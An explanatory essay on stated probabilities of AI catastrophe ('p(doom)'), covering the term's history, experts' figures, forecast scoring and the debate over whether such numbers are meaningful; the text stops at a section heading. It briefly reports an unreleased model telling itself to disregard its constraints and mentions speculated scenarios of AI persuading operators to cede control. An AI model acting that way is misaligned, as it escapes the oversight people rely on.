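# Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe from people without a scored forecasting record

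## What a stated probability of AI doom is, and what a scored record looks like

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The exact catastrophe depends on the speaker. Researchers, company executives and journalists exchange these figures, mostly as percentages, but very few of them have made forecasts that someone later scored for accuracy. Critics and defenders disagree about whether stating a number still makes a belief more rigorous or only makes it look precise.

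The introductory explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* describes the figure as the chance that a catastrophe happens, and warns against taking "doom" to mean that it is inevitable. A speaker can give a high figure and still think the catastrophe avoidable.

### From a forum comment to the headlines

The abbreviation "p(doom)" seems to date from a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members take a close interest in probability and dangerous technology. The commenter, a programmer named Tim Tyler, was sceptical of doom predictions. He wrote that people had wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and wondered why they overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He guessed that one reason was attention-seeking, and noted that people had listened when the astronomer Martin Rees put a probability of 0.5 in a book. Tyler meant the end of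 the world from any cause, and the narrower sense of doom by AI came later.

According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term P(doom) was an inside joke among rationalists and AI researchers for more than a decade. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and two of the field's most eminent scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. In October 2026, a month after a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic gave a probability of human extinction in a widely read post, the economist Tim Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026).

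### The range of published figures

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, is at the bottom of the range. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* reported his figure in April 2024 as below 0.01%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, is near the top. Lists of such figures usually give his as "above 95%". *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom*, a 2025 New York Times profile, reports a more exact figure. Yudkowsky told the reporter at their first meeting that the reporter had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

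| Speaker | Date | Figure | The catastrophe | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | April 2024 | below 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity (TechRadar's gloss) | none given |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | October 2023 | 10% | existential catastrophe from AI | a hundred years, in his book *The Precipice* |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years |
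| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | "the existential threat" | none given |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | "turns out catastrophic" | none given |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | December 2024 | 50% | AI systems wipe everyone out | expressly undefined |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | reported September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the person he is talking to | none given |

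Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has the highest stated probability of AI doom, above Yudkowsky's. Different outlets have attributed 99.99% and 99.999999% to him. Surveys of less famous researchers give lower figures. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a hundred years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median 5%, so a minority with high figures raised the mean. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites an earlier survey of 738 people who had attended two large AI conferences. Of those surveyed, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome.

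The speakers' estimates cover different events. Some people mean literal extinction, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The *List of p(doom) values* from the campaign group PauseAI is broader still, and may count a pandemic that kills a large part of the population or a nuclear war that AI sets off. Amodei's phrase to a reporter, "really, really badly", repeated in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), could describe a world in which most people are alive. Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) at Amodei's company, seems to have meant that everyone dies, judging from the post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's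 "above 10%" may therefore not reflect a disagreement. A few speakers give each event its own figure. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, gave 20% for the death of most humans and 46% for an irreversibly spoiled future.

Deadlines matter at least as much, and PauseAI complains that speakers often leave them out. The chance that something happens by 2036 can't exceed the chance that it happens by 2100. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade. If the same risk recurred in each of ten decades, the risk for the century would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ord's 10% covers the whole century, which by the same arithmetic comes to about 1% a decade. Nobody claims that the risk is spread so evenly, but two people who both say "ten per cent" can still disagree widely. Some estimates may have no deadline at all. Isaac King remarks in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that the podcaster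 Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills us.

Some stated probabilities apply only if a certain kind of AI is built. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was asked about extinction from badly made AI. He gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI, and added that he doubted anybody had a good estimate. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% if somebody creates a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. To compare such a figure with an unconditional one, a reader has to multiply it by the chance that the condition comes true. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 40% likely this century, and doom 50% likely if it arrives, has an unconditional figure of 20% from that route. Bengio explained part of his calculation. He started from a 50% chance of human-level AI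 within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or its users would then turn it on humanity at scale. Those multiply to more than 25%, so further considerations must have brought him down to 20%.

Figures also go out of date. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his estimate was above 80% and had been about 20% two years before. When LeCun gave his figure in 2024, he said AI doom was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In September 2026, Axios reported that he called any guess a wild one and doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a far weaker claim, since hardly anyone thinks nuclear war is as improbable as a fatal asteroid strike. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart on the website of Simon Fraser University in Canada, rightly advises caution in any direct comparison.

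### A degree of belief

P(doom) is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Someone who says 20% is stating a degree of belief, not a rate counted from past cases. The Cosmos Institute's essay opens with a number that was counted. In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, worked through parish death records and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. That figure is a frequency, and anyone with the same records could count again.

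A probability calculated from known odds or counted cases looks the same in print as one that expresses a person's confidence. PauseAI's list ranks the estimates of scientists and executives alongside Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumps. The odds of Russian roulette follow from the number of chambers in the revolver, and doctors can count how many patients survive a chest wound. Yudkowsky's estimate, listed a little above ten pulls of the trigger, expresses how sure he is.

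A standard way to give a credence a definite meaning in philosophy and economics is to ask for a betting price. A person whose credence in rain is 20% should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. The LessWrong post *how to define p doom and why it matters* points out that the payout is worthless when the bet is on an apocalypse. A ticket that pays a dollar after human extinction has no value to anyone, however likely extinction is. The opposite ticket, which pays if humanity survives, pays in every future where its owner could spend the money, so people should offer much the same price for it whether or not they expect doom, and their bets would not reveal what they believe.

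### How forecasters get a score

Credences about ordinary events can also be checked against outcomes. An observer learns almost nothing about a forecaster from one forecast of an 80% chance of rain, because both rain and sunshine are compatible with it. The observer can learn a good deal from a scored record, which is a large set of forecasts stated in advance as probabilities and graded against what happened.

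A scored record shows a forecaster's calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

Suppose that Ann forecasts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and that it rains on eight of them. Her calibration is perfect. To grade her, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts:

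Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 means every forecast was certain and right, and a score of 1 means every forecast was certain and wrong. Someone who always says 50% always gets 0.25. On each of the eight wet days, Ann's forecast is off by 0.2, which squares to 0.04. On each of the two dry days it is off by 0.8, which squares to 0.64. The total is 0.32 plus 1.28, or 1.60, and the average over ten days is 0.16.

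Beth forecasts the same ten days. On five of them she says 100%, and it rains on all five. On the other five she says 60%, and it rains on three. She is also perfectly calibrated. Her first five forecasts each score 0. The other five add three times 0.16 and twice 0.36, for a total of 1.20, so her average over the ten days is 0.12. She beats Ann because she can tell which days are more likely to have rain. Anyone could match Ann's record by looking up how often it rains at that time of year.

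Carl gives a 60% chance of rain on every day that turns out wet and 40% on every day that turns out dry. He separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, but his probabilities are far too close to 50%, so he scores 0.16 every day. He ends up with the same score as Ann for the opposite reason.

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to take the score apart:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

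The last term depends only on b, the share of days on which it rained, and measures how hard the set was to forecast. Here b is 0.8, so the term is 0.16 for all three forecasters. Ann has no calibration error and no discrimination, so her score is 0.16. It rained on 100% of the days in one of Beth's groups and 60% in the other. Both are 0.2 away from the average, which gives her a discrimination of 0.04 and a score of 0.12. Carl has the maximum discrimination, 0.16, but his calibration error is also 0.16, so his score is the same as Ann's. Anyone who had studied his record could correct for this error by reading his "60%" as "it will rain".

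The other common measure is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, Ann averages −0.50 and Beth −0.34, and closer to zero is better. The two measures treat confident errors differently. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong loses 0.98 on the Brier score, and one who says 99.999% and is wrong loses almost the same. On the logarithmic score the losses are 4.6 and 11.5, and the loss for a wrong forecast of 100% is infinite. If any of Beth's five certainties had been wrong, her average would have been minus infinity.

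Yudkowsky's 99.5%, the figure he gave the reporter, is at the upper end of the table. Hinton had attributed 99.999% to him, and the website of Yudkowsky's book corrects this, calling 99.999% an "insane" degree of confidence. The difference matters under the logarithmic score, where the penalty for an error at 99.5% is 5.3, less than half the penalty at 99.999%. A person who was well calibrated at 99.999% would be wrong about once in a hundred thousand such statements.

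Under both measures, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and announces q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Exaggerating to win attention, or shading the number toward what colleagues think, makes the expected score worse. This encourages honesty only if someone eventually scores the forecasts.

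### What "no calibration record" can mean

Critics of P(doom) often object that the people who state it have no calibration record. The phrase can refer to three quite different gaps.

Often it means that nobody has ever scored the speaker on anything. Most of the people in the table are scientists or executives, whose jobs don't involve giving probabilities for others to grade. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *On being wrong about AI* that it might be wisest to admit that he is not and never has been a "prognosticator", instead of letting people talk him into predictions that he later regrets. People kept asking, and in October 2026 he gave a range of 5 to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. When an unscored person says 20%, neither the listener nor the speaker can know whether to take the number at face value, like Ann's,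 or adjust it, like Carl's. This gap is the easiest to close, because anyone can enter a forecasting tournament and get a score.

Other speakers have a scored record, but on other kinds of question. PauseAI's list includes Eli Lifland, whom it describes as a top competitive forecaster, and Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, who put his figure at 5 to 10% in January 2025. It also has an entry for superforecasters, whom organisers selected for high accuracy in earlier scored tournaments. Outcomes have tested these people's probabilities, sometimes hundreds of them, but on elections and other events that resolve within months or a few years. How much a good score on those questions supports a forecast about the end of humanity depends on whether the skill carries over, and the record can't show whether it does.

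The third gap comes from the event being forecast, and practice can't close it. Jake Gold, a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Hubinger's forecast comes due in September 2036, but it can be scored only if people are still around, in which case it will earn a Brier score of 0.01 or somewhat worse. Mostaque's 50% has no time limit, so humanity's survival will never count as a miss. Irving's figure can't be scored if nobody builds a superintelligence. Ordinary calibration also requires many similar events, so that one can check whether those the forecaster gave a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time, but humanity can go extinct only once.

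Most of the speakers in the table probably have no scored record, and they cannot get one from the event they are estimating. Hinton, who has put his figure at 10 to 20%, himself told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", in remarks that Axios quoted in September 2026. He could have said that he was seriously worried without giving a percentage. What, if anything, does the number add?

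## The case for stating a number

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, has defended such numbers for years on his blog. In his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), he argues for percentages that, unlike Graunt's, don't come from counting cases. He sees no difference in kind between figures for a presidential election, a Mars landing before 2050 and the destruction of humanity by AI.

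### "Very unlikely" and 5%

Alexander imagines that space agencies hire a team of experts to find out whether people can land on Mars by 2050. The experts have no formula, but they notice that the rockets are flawed and the task is harder than anyone thought, so their leader reports that a landing is "very unlikely". Hardly anybody would object to that. But a landing on Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is one in the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. To distinguish these cases in words, the leader needs more phrases, and her readers need to know what each one means. They already know what 5% means. "Unlikely" also covers both 5% and 25%, and a space agency might plan quite differently for each.

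People can agree on a phrase and mean very different odds by it. In March 1951 an official American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues on his board who had agreed the wording with him what they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

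Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American military chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The general who drafted the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. David Wark reports in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that a survey found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and its near equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

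Kent's remedy was a chart that tied phrases to odds. He and a colleague started with eleven phrases but cut them to five because they decided their evidence was too inexact for such fine distinctions. The lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", stood for 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. That range includes both Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe and a 3% estimate, but a person who believes there is a one in ten chance of losing everything would be unlikely to choose those words. Many published estimates of AI doom are similarly small, and ordinary language has few words for distinguishing between small probabilities.

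Kent also made a rule that supports the case against stating a number. He reserved the bare word "possible" for important events about which an analyst can say only that they are neither certain nor impossible, and he forbade colleagues to modify it, as in "distinctly possible" or "seriously possible". Although he was a leading advocate of quoting odds, he thought analysts could not give them for some events. Critics of P(doom) would say the end of humanity is one of those events.

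### What rounding costs

Alexander defends percentages against the usual complaint that they imply more precision than anyone has. He argues that people who use probabilities are often well calibrated, and that when superforecasters say 23% instead of 20%, the extra precision carries information. He doesn't name the studies he has in mind, but Friedman and colleagues tested much the same idea on a large scale.

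Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. The sample was 1,832 volunteers who had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Together they made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The researchers scored the percentages as given, then rounded each one to the middle of a wider band, as if the volunteer had used a phrase, and scored it again. With two bands, every forecast below 50% becomes 25% and every forecast above 50% becomes 75%. Three bands correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. For seven bands they tried both equal steps and the phrases that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, whose lowest and highest bands are only about five points wide.

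The table shows how much the Brier score rose on average, so a bigger percentage means a bigger loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, in groups | 0.136 | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
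| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

The losses in the bottom row are so large because rounding can multiply a very small score. A superforecaster who says 2% about an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. If the researchers round that forecast to 25%, the score is 0.0625, which is still good but more than 150 times as large. A few such questions raise the average, and the median loss for superforecasters with two bands was 142%. The official phrases did much better than equal bands because 2% and 12% fall under different phrases.

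Most people who state a P(doom) are more like the untrained volunteers than the superforecasters. For the untrained, a percentage was clearly better than a bare "likely" or "unlikely" but barely better than a decent scale of seven phrases. Phrases in ordinary use probably do a good deal worse than these figures suggest, because the method assumes every reader takes a phrase to mean the middle of its band. Kent's colleagues read a single phrase as anything from 20% to 80%.

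The results for small probabilities matter most here. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision brought especially large gains on very rare events. The published figures show this for superforecasters. When the researchers replaced all their forecasts below about 14% with 7%, their Brier scores got 86% worse on average. For the volunteers as a whole, the same change made the average score 3.4% worse and the median score slightly better. Both improved on the logarithmic score. Rounding can only help people whose extreme forecasts are too extreme, and other work on the tournament supports this explanation. *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with about 3% overconfidence, which was greatest in the most confident forecasts. LeCun's "below 0.01%" and Ord's 10% differ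 by more than a factor of a thousand, but both lie in the lowest band, where the typical volunteer's fine distinctions did not improve accuracy.

Friedman and colleagues estimated that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven bands of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. Their test was cautious and would miss small benefits from finer distinctions, but it gives only weak support to the claim about 23% and 20%. Among people with similar Brier scores, a higher degree or better numeracy made no detectable difference to how finely they could distinguish probabilities. An hour's training in probability did help, as did working in a team. People who answered more questions also made finer distinctions, although a longer record makes small losses of accuracy easier to detect. These results give no reason to think that a career in computer science teaches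 anyone to tell 10% from 15%, though it may teach them a great deal about AI.

All of these volunteers knew that they would be scored. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), in the first two years the organisers told forecasters to aim for the lowest possible Brier score, showed them their own scores on leader boards, and put the best 2% of the first year into elite teams. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Friedman and colleagues, whose typical forecast came 76 days before the question closed, warn that their data can't describe forecasts with horizons of several years. They compared scored forecasters' numbers with rounded versions of the same numbers. Nobody in the study was in the position of a chief executive who gives a percentage in an interview and gets no feedback on it. The rounding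 method could show whether such a person's digits meant anything, but only with outcomes to check them against.

### Numbers for events that happen once

A different objection is that a probability has no meaning for an event that can't be repeated. Alexander's example is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who win contests and work as consultants. Suppose a client asks whether Congress will impeach Joe Biden, and the team says 17%. Nobody can rerun the presidency to check the figure, but it is still worth paying for. The team is well calibrated, so a client who changed the figure to 83% would do worse over many such questions. Other good forecasters would independently arrive at a similar number, and it goes up with news that makes impeachment more likely. An oil trader who cared about impeachment would make better decisions with it than with a random number. If a sceptic insists that it still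 isn't a real probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

I think this argument succeeds against the sceptic about one-off events, but Alexander stretches it too far.

 

Alexander also gives a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100, and asks readers to treat that figure like the 17%. But almost everything that made the 17% valuable came from Samotsvety's record, and Alexander himself says an ordinary reader's estimate of the same probability would be worse. Without a record, an outsider can check only whether he revises the 20% sensibly as news comes in and whether other informed people give similar figures. They don't, and LeCun's and Hinton's estimates are at least a thousandfold apart. It is also unclear whether Samotsvety's own skill would carry over to forecasting human extinction.

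### A conclusion and its reasons

Alexander thinks critics who accuse people of using P(doom) as a substitute for reasoning are confusing a report of someone's belief with an argument for it. A probability is the result of reasoning, whether that reasoning took hundreds of hours or two seconds. "Bengio's P(doom) is 20%" reports what Bengio believes, just as "climatologists believe global warming is real" reports what climatologists believe. From either statement, a listener learns that somebody knowledgeable has found some arguments convincing, and anyone who wants the arguments can go and read them.

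He is right about the logic, and a critic who attacks the number for not being an argument misses its purpose. But the comparison with climatologists is too generous. Climatologists' belief is good evidence for an outsider because they agree, and AI researchers don't. When eminent people report opposite conclusions, the outsider still has to examine their reasons.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He describes the debate as having layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at the bottom, then the standard replies, then the replies to those replies. He now thinks that when he argued with Yudkowsky in January 2025, he offered little beyond the bottom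 layer. His main point was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. He has read a good deal since, and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

Stating numbers still makes parts of Gowers's argument more precise. He asks what he would owe his small grandson if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, a sharper question than a vague worry would raise. He also writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a thousandth of a little over eight billion people, so the figure is right only if he means 0.1 percentage points. If he meant a thousandth of an existing 10% risk, the answer would be about 800,000. Nobody has shown that mathematicians can achieve either reduction, and Gowers writes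 "if", but a reader can see what would have to be true for his estimate to hold.

### Consistency without a record

Readers can check a person's probabilities against one another even if that person has no scored forecasting record. Someone who gives AI a 30% chance of killing everybody and a 20% chance of killing more than half of all people has made a mistake, whatever happens. So has someone whose probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. When a disaster requires several steps, its probability must equal the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second if the first happens, and so on.

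In July 2023, Bengio put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 20%. He also published two steps behind that figure, a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance of its use against humanity. These multiply to more than 25%, so if they were his whole argument, his total is too low.

They probably weren't. The month before, Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, had invited experts to work out the risk from four statements. A is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford. B is that someone will then deliberately give such an AI a goal with catastrophic consequences. C is that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is that existing defences will protect humanity anyway. His formula is:

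Risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail, which the two published steps leave out. If A and the bracketed part are each 50%, the defences must have an 80% chance of failing to give a risk of 20%. If the bracketed part is 100%, they must have a 40% chance of failing. On this reading, Bengio believed the defences had between a 20% and a 60% chance of holding.

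This reconstruction could be wrong. Statement A is more demanding than "human-level", and Bengio meant the formula for a world with no new regulation, whereas his 20% may allow for some. He may also have named a round figure that felt right. Still, the gap lets a reader ask him which defences he had in mind and why they should hold against a superhuman AI even one time in five. If he had said only that he was very worried, nobody would have known that a step was missing.

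Consistency is still a weak test. In Bengio's formula, factors of 1%, 10% and 10% produce a risk of 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit, and factors of 99.9%, 99.9% and 99.7% produce 99.5%, the figure Yudkowsky gave the reporter. Both calculations are correct. A person who finds a contradiction can also remove it by changing whichever number is most convenient, and keep the same total.

### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

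Another complaint is that nobody knows enough about AI to give a probability. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of information behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin biased in an unknown direction. Someone who knows almost nothing about a process should also say 50% if it might be a coin, a roulette wheel or a presidential election, and Alexander has sorted its results into "heads" and "tails" without telling anyone which is which. He adds that ordinary language works the same way. A philosopher who has studied religion all his life and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure" about God, and anyone who cares about the difference can ask them.

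The difference does show up when new evidence arrives. Suppose the second coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and nobody knows which side. After one head, the chance of another on the next toss rises from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For the fair coin it stays at 50%. Hendrycks's estimate of AI doom went from about 20% to above 80% in two years, which suggests that the 20% was more like the second coin. Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about Mars or impeachment. Intelligence analysts have a separate term, "confidence", for how sound the basis for a probability is, though Friedman and colleagues remark that many analysts confuse it with the probability itself.

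Alexander then goes further and claims that a person with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This seems wrong, because the person's answer would depend on how the outcomes were listed, even if they learned nothing new. The claim relies on what philosophers call the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every outcome when you have no reason to favour any of them. With two outcomes, destruction and survival, each gets 50%. If the outcomes are that nobody builds a powerful AI, that people build one and control it, that they lose control and recover, and that AI destroys the world, destruction gets 25%. If they are survival, destruction by accident and destruction by design, destruction gets 67%.

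The rule also fails the consistency test. Someone equally ignorant about AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would have to give each a 50% chance of being the thing that ends the world, for an impossible total of 150%. The 50% is right for Alexander's mystery process only because he shuffled the labels. If nobody can tell which result "heads" stands for, heads can't be likelier than tails. That reasoning doesn't apply to "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't", because nobody has shuffled those labels.

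He replies to people who dislike the 50% that they are not really ignorant. They know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted for eons, so they should start with a low probability. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so they shouldn't treat AI as a typical technology. Then they have to weigh the arguments and arrive at an estimate.

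This is a good answer to anyone who says that we know nothing, and it makes the 50% claim harmless, since that claim applies to nobody. But we may still not know enough to settle on a number. The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the use of explicit probabilities among effective altruists, compares two poker players. One knows the deck and the rules, and does well to calculate the odds of an opponent's hand. The other has never heard of a card game. He can see a table, some people and some pieces of card, so he isn't totally ignorant, but he would be foolish to start calculating before asking what everyone was doing. Someone thinking about superhuman AI is presumably between the two, knowing roughly some of the ways things could go but not whether there are others. By Alexander's considerations, that person should start below 50% and go higher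 than for a walnut cracker. Choosing between 1% and 20% is left to judgement, and the critics distrust that judgement.

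## The case that the numbers are intuitions made to look like measurements

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for that distrust in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, everybody would demand evidence. They think people forget to do this with AI because most probabilities in public life come from some grounded method, so a percentage looks more trustworthy than a worry put into words. They republished the essay in October 2026, and say in the new preface that the estimates are no more rigorous than two years earlier.

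### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade someone who doubts a probability estimate. A forecaster can point to similar past cases, derive the figure from a model that both sides trust, or ask the doubter to rely on the forecaster's judgement. They argue that human extinction from AI has no similar past cases and no trusted model, so forecasters can only ask doubters to rely on their judgement.

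Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and narrow the group by age or type of car. Statisticians call such a group a reference class. Nobody can say which class is correct, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. The choice matters more for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research produced the term "superforecaster", said a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion.

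Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and they agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than anything Tetlock had in mind. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

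A trusted model can make up for missing cases, as Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the curve to impacts larger than any observed. Researchers can use data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. A skeptic can check each step. Narayanan and Kapoor say the method works only because the system is purely physical. That slightly exaggerates, since the number of deaths would also depend on how people behaved when the harvests failed, but the odds of an impact are a matter of physics.

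In the nearest equivalent for AI, several researchers have assumed that an AI as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, and then estimated that number. Both steps are much less certain than the asteroid calculation, and they bear only on when such an AI might arrive, not on whether anyone could control it.

A reader of the essay also pointed out that AI forecasts, unlike asteroid forecasts, have no baseline that assumes people do nothing. Astronomers can calculate the odds of an impact if no one intervenes, and a government can judge a deflection plan against those odds. But AI wouldn't exist without people, and companies make it more controllable in the ordinary course of improving their products. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may be assuming a great deal of safety work or none.

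Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster who relies on judgement is still reasoning from past cases or from some picture of how the world works, but no longer has to show the reasoning. They read the forecasters' written reasons from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which superforecasters and experts estimated threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Hardly anyone had used a quantitative model. Some suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give up control, or might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everybody. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's. They also don't think a good record of forecasting elections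 would make these estimates more credible, because it doesn't show skill at estimating extinction risk and because scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate very rare risks.

Even a good model would not remove the guesswork. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the possibility of error. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made this point about improbable catastrophes in general. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who follows his advice to allow for such errors ends up with a guess, because no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong.

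Some evidence does bear on the probability of AI catastrophe. Most technologies don't destroy the world, as Alexander points out, which is a reason for a lower figure. In September 2026, according to a CNN story that Scripps News published, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had told itself to disregard its normal constraints, which is a reason for a somewhat higher one. But nobody can derive a specific figure, such as 3% or 12%, from either fact. The starting point also depends on the comparison, since someone who compares AI with earlier machines will start near zero, while someone who thinks of what humans have done to less intelligent species will start much higher.

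Their objection is narrower than the essay's title might suggest. They say they largely agree with Alexander about probabilities for one-off events, but they consider estimates of this particular event unreliable and unjustified, and they allow that this could change in theory. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private companies. They favour forecasts of AI's performance on tests and its effects on jobs, where a forecaster can build a record. Narayanan advises a panel that makes forecasts about AI for the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. They do not accuse anyone of intending to mislead, and they address the preface to the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers.

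### Reasons the public can inspect

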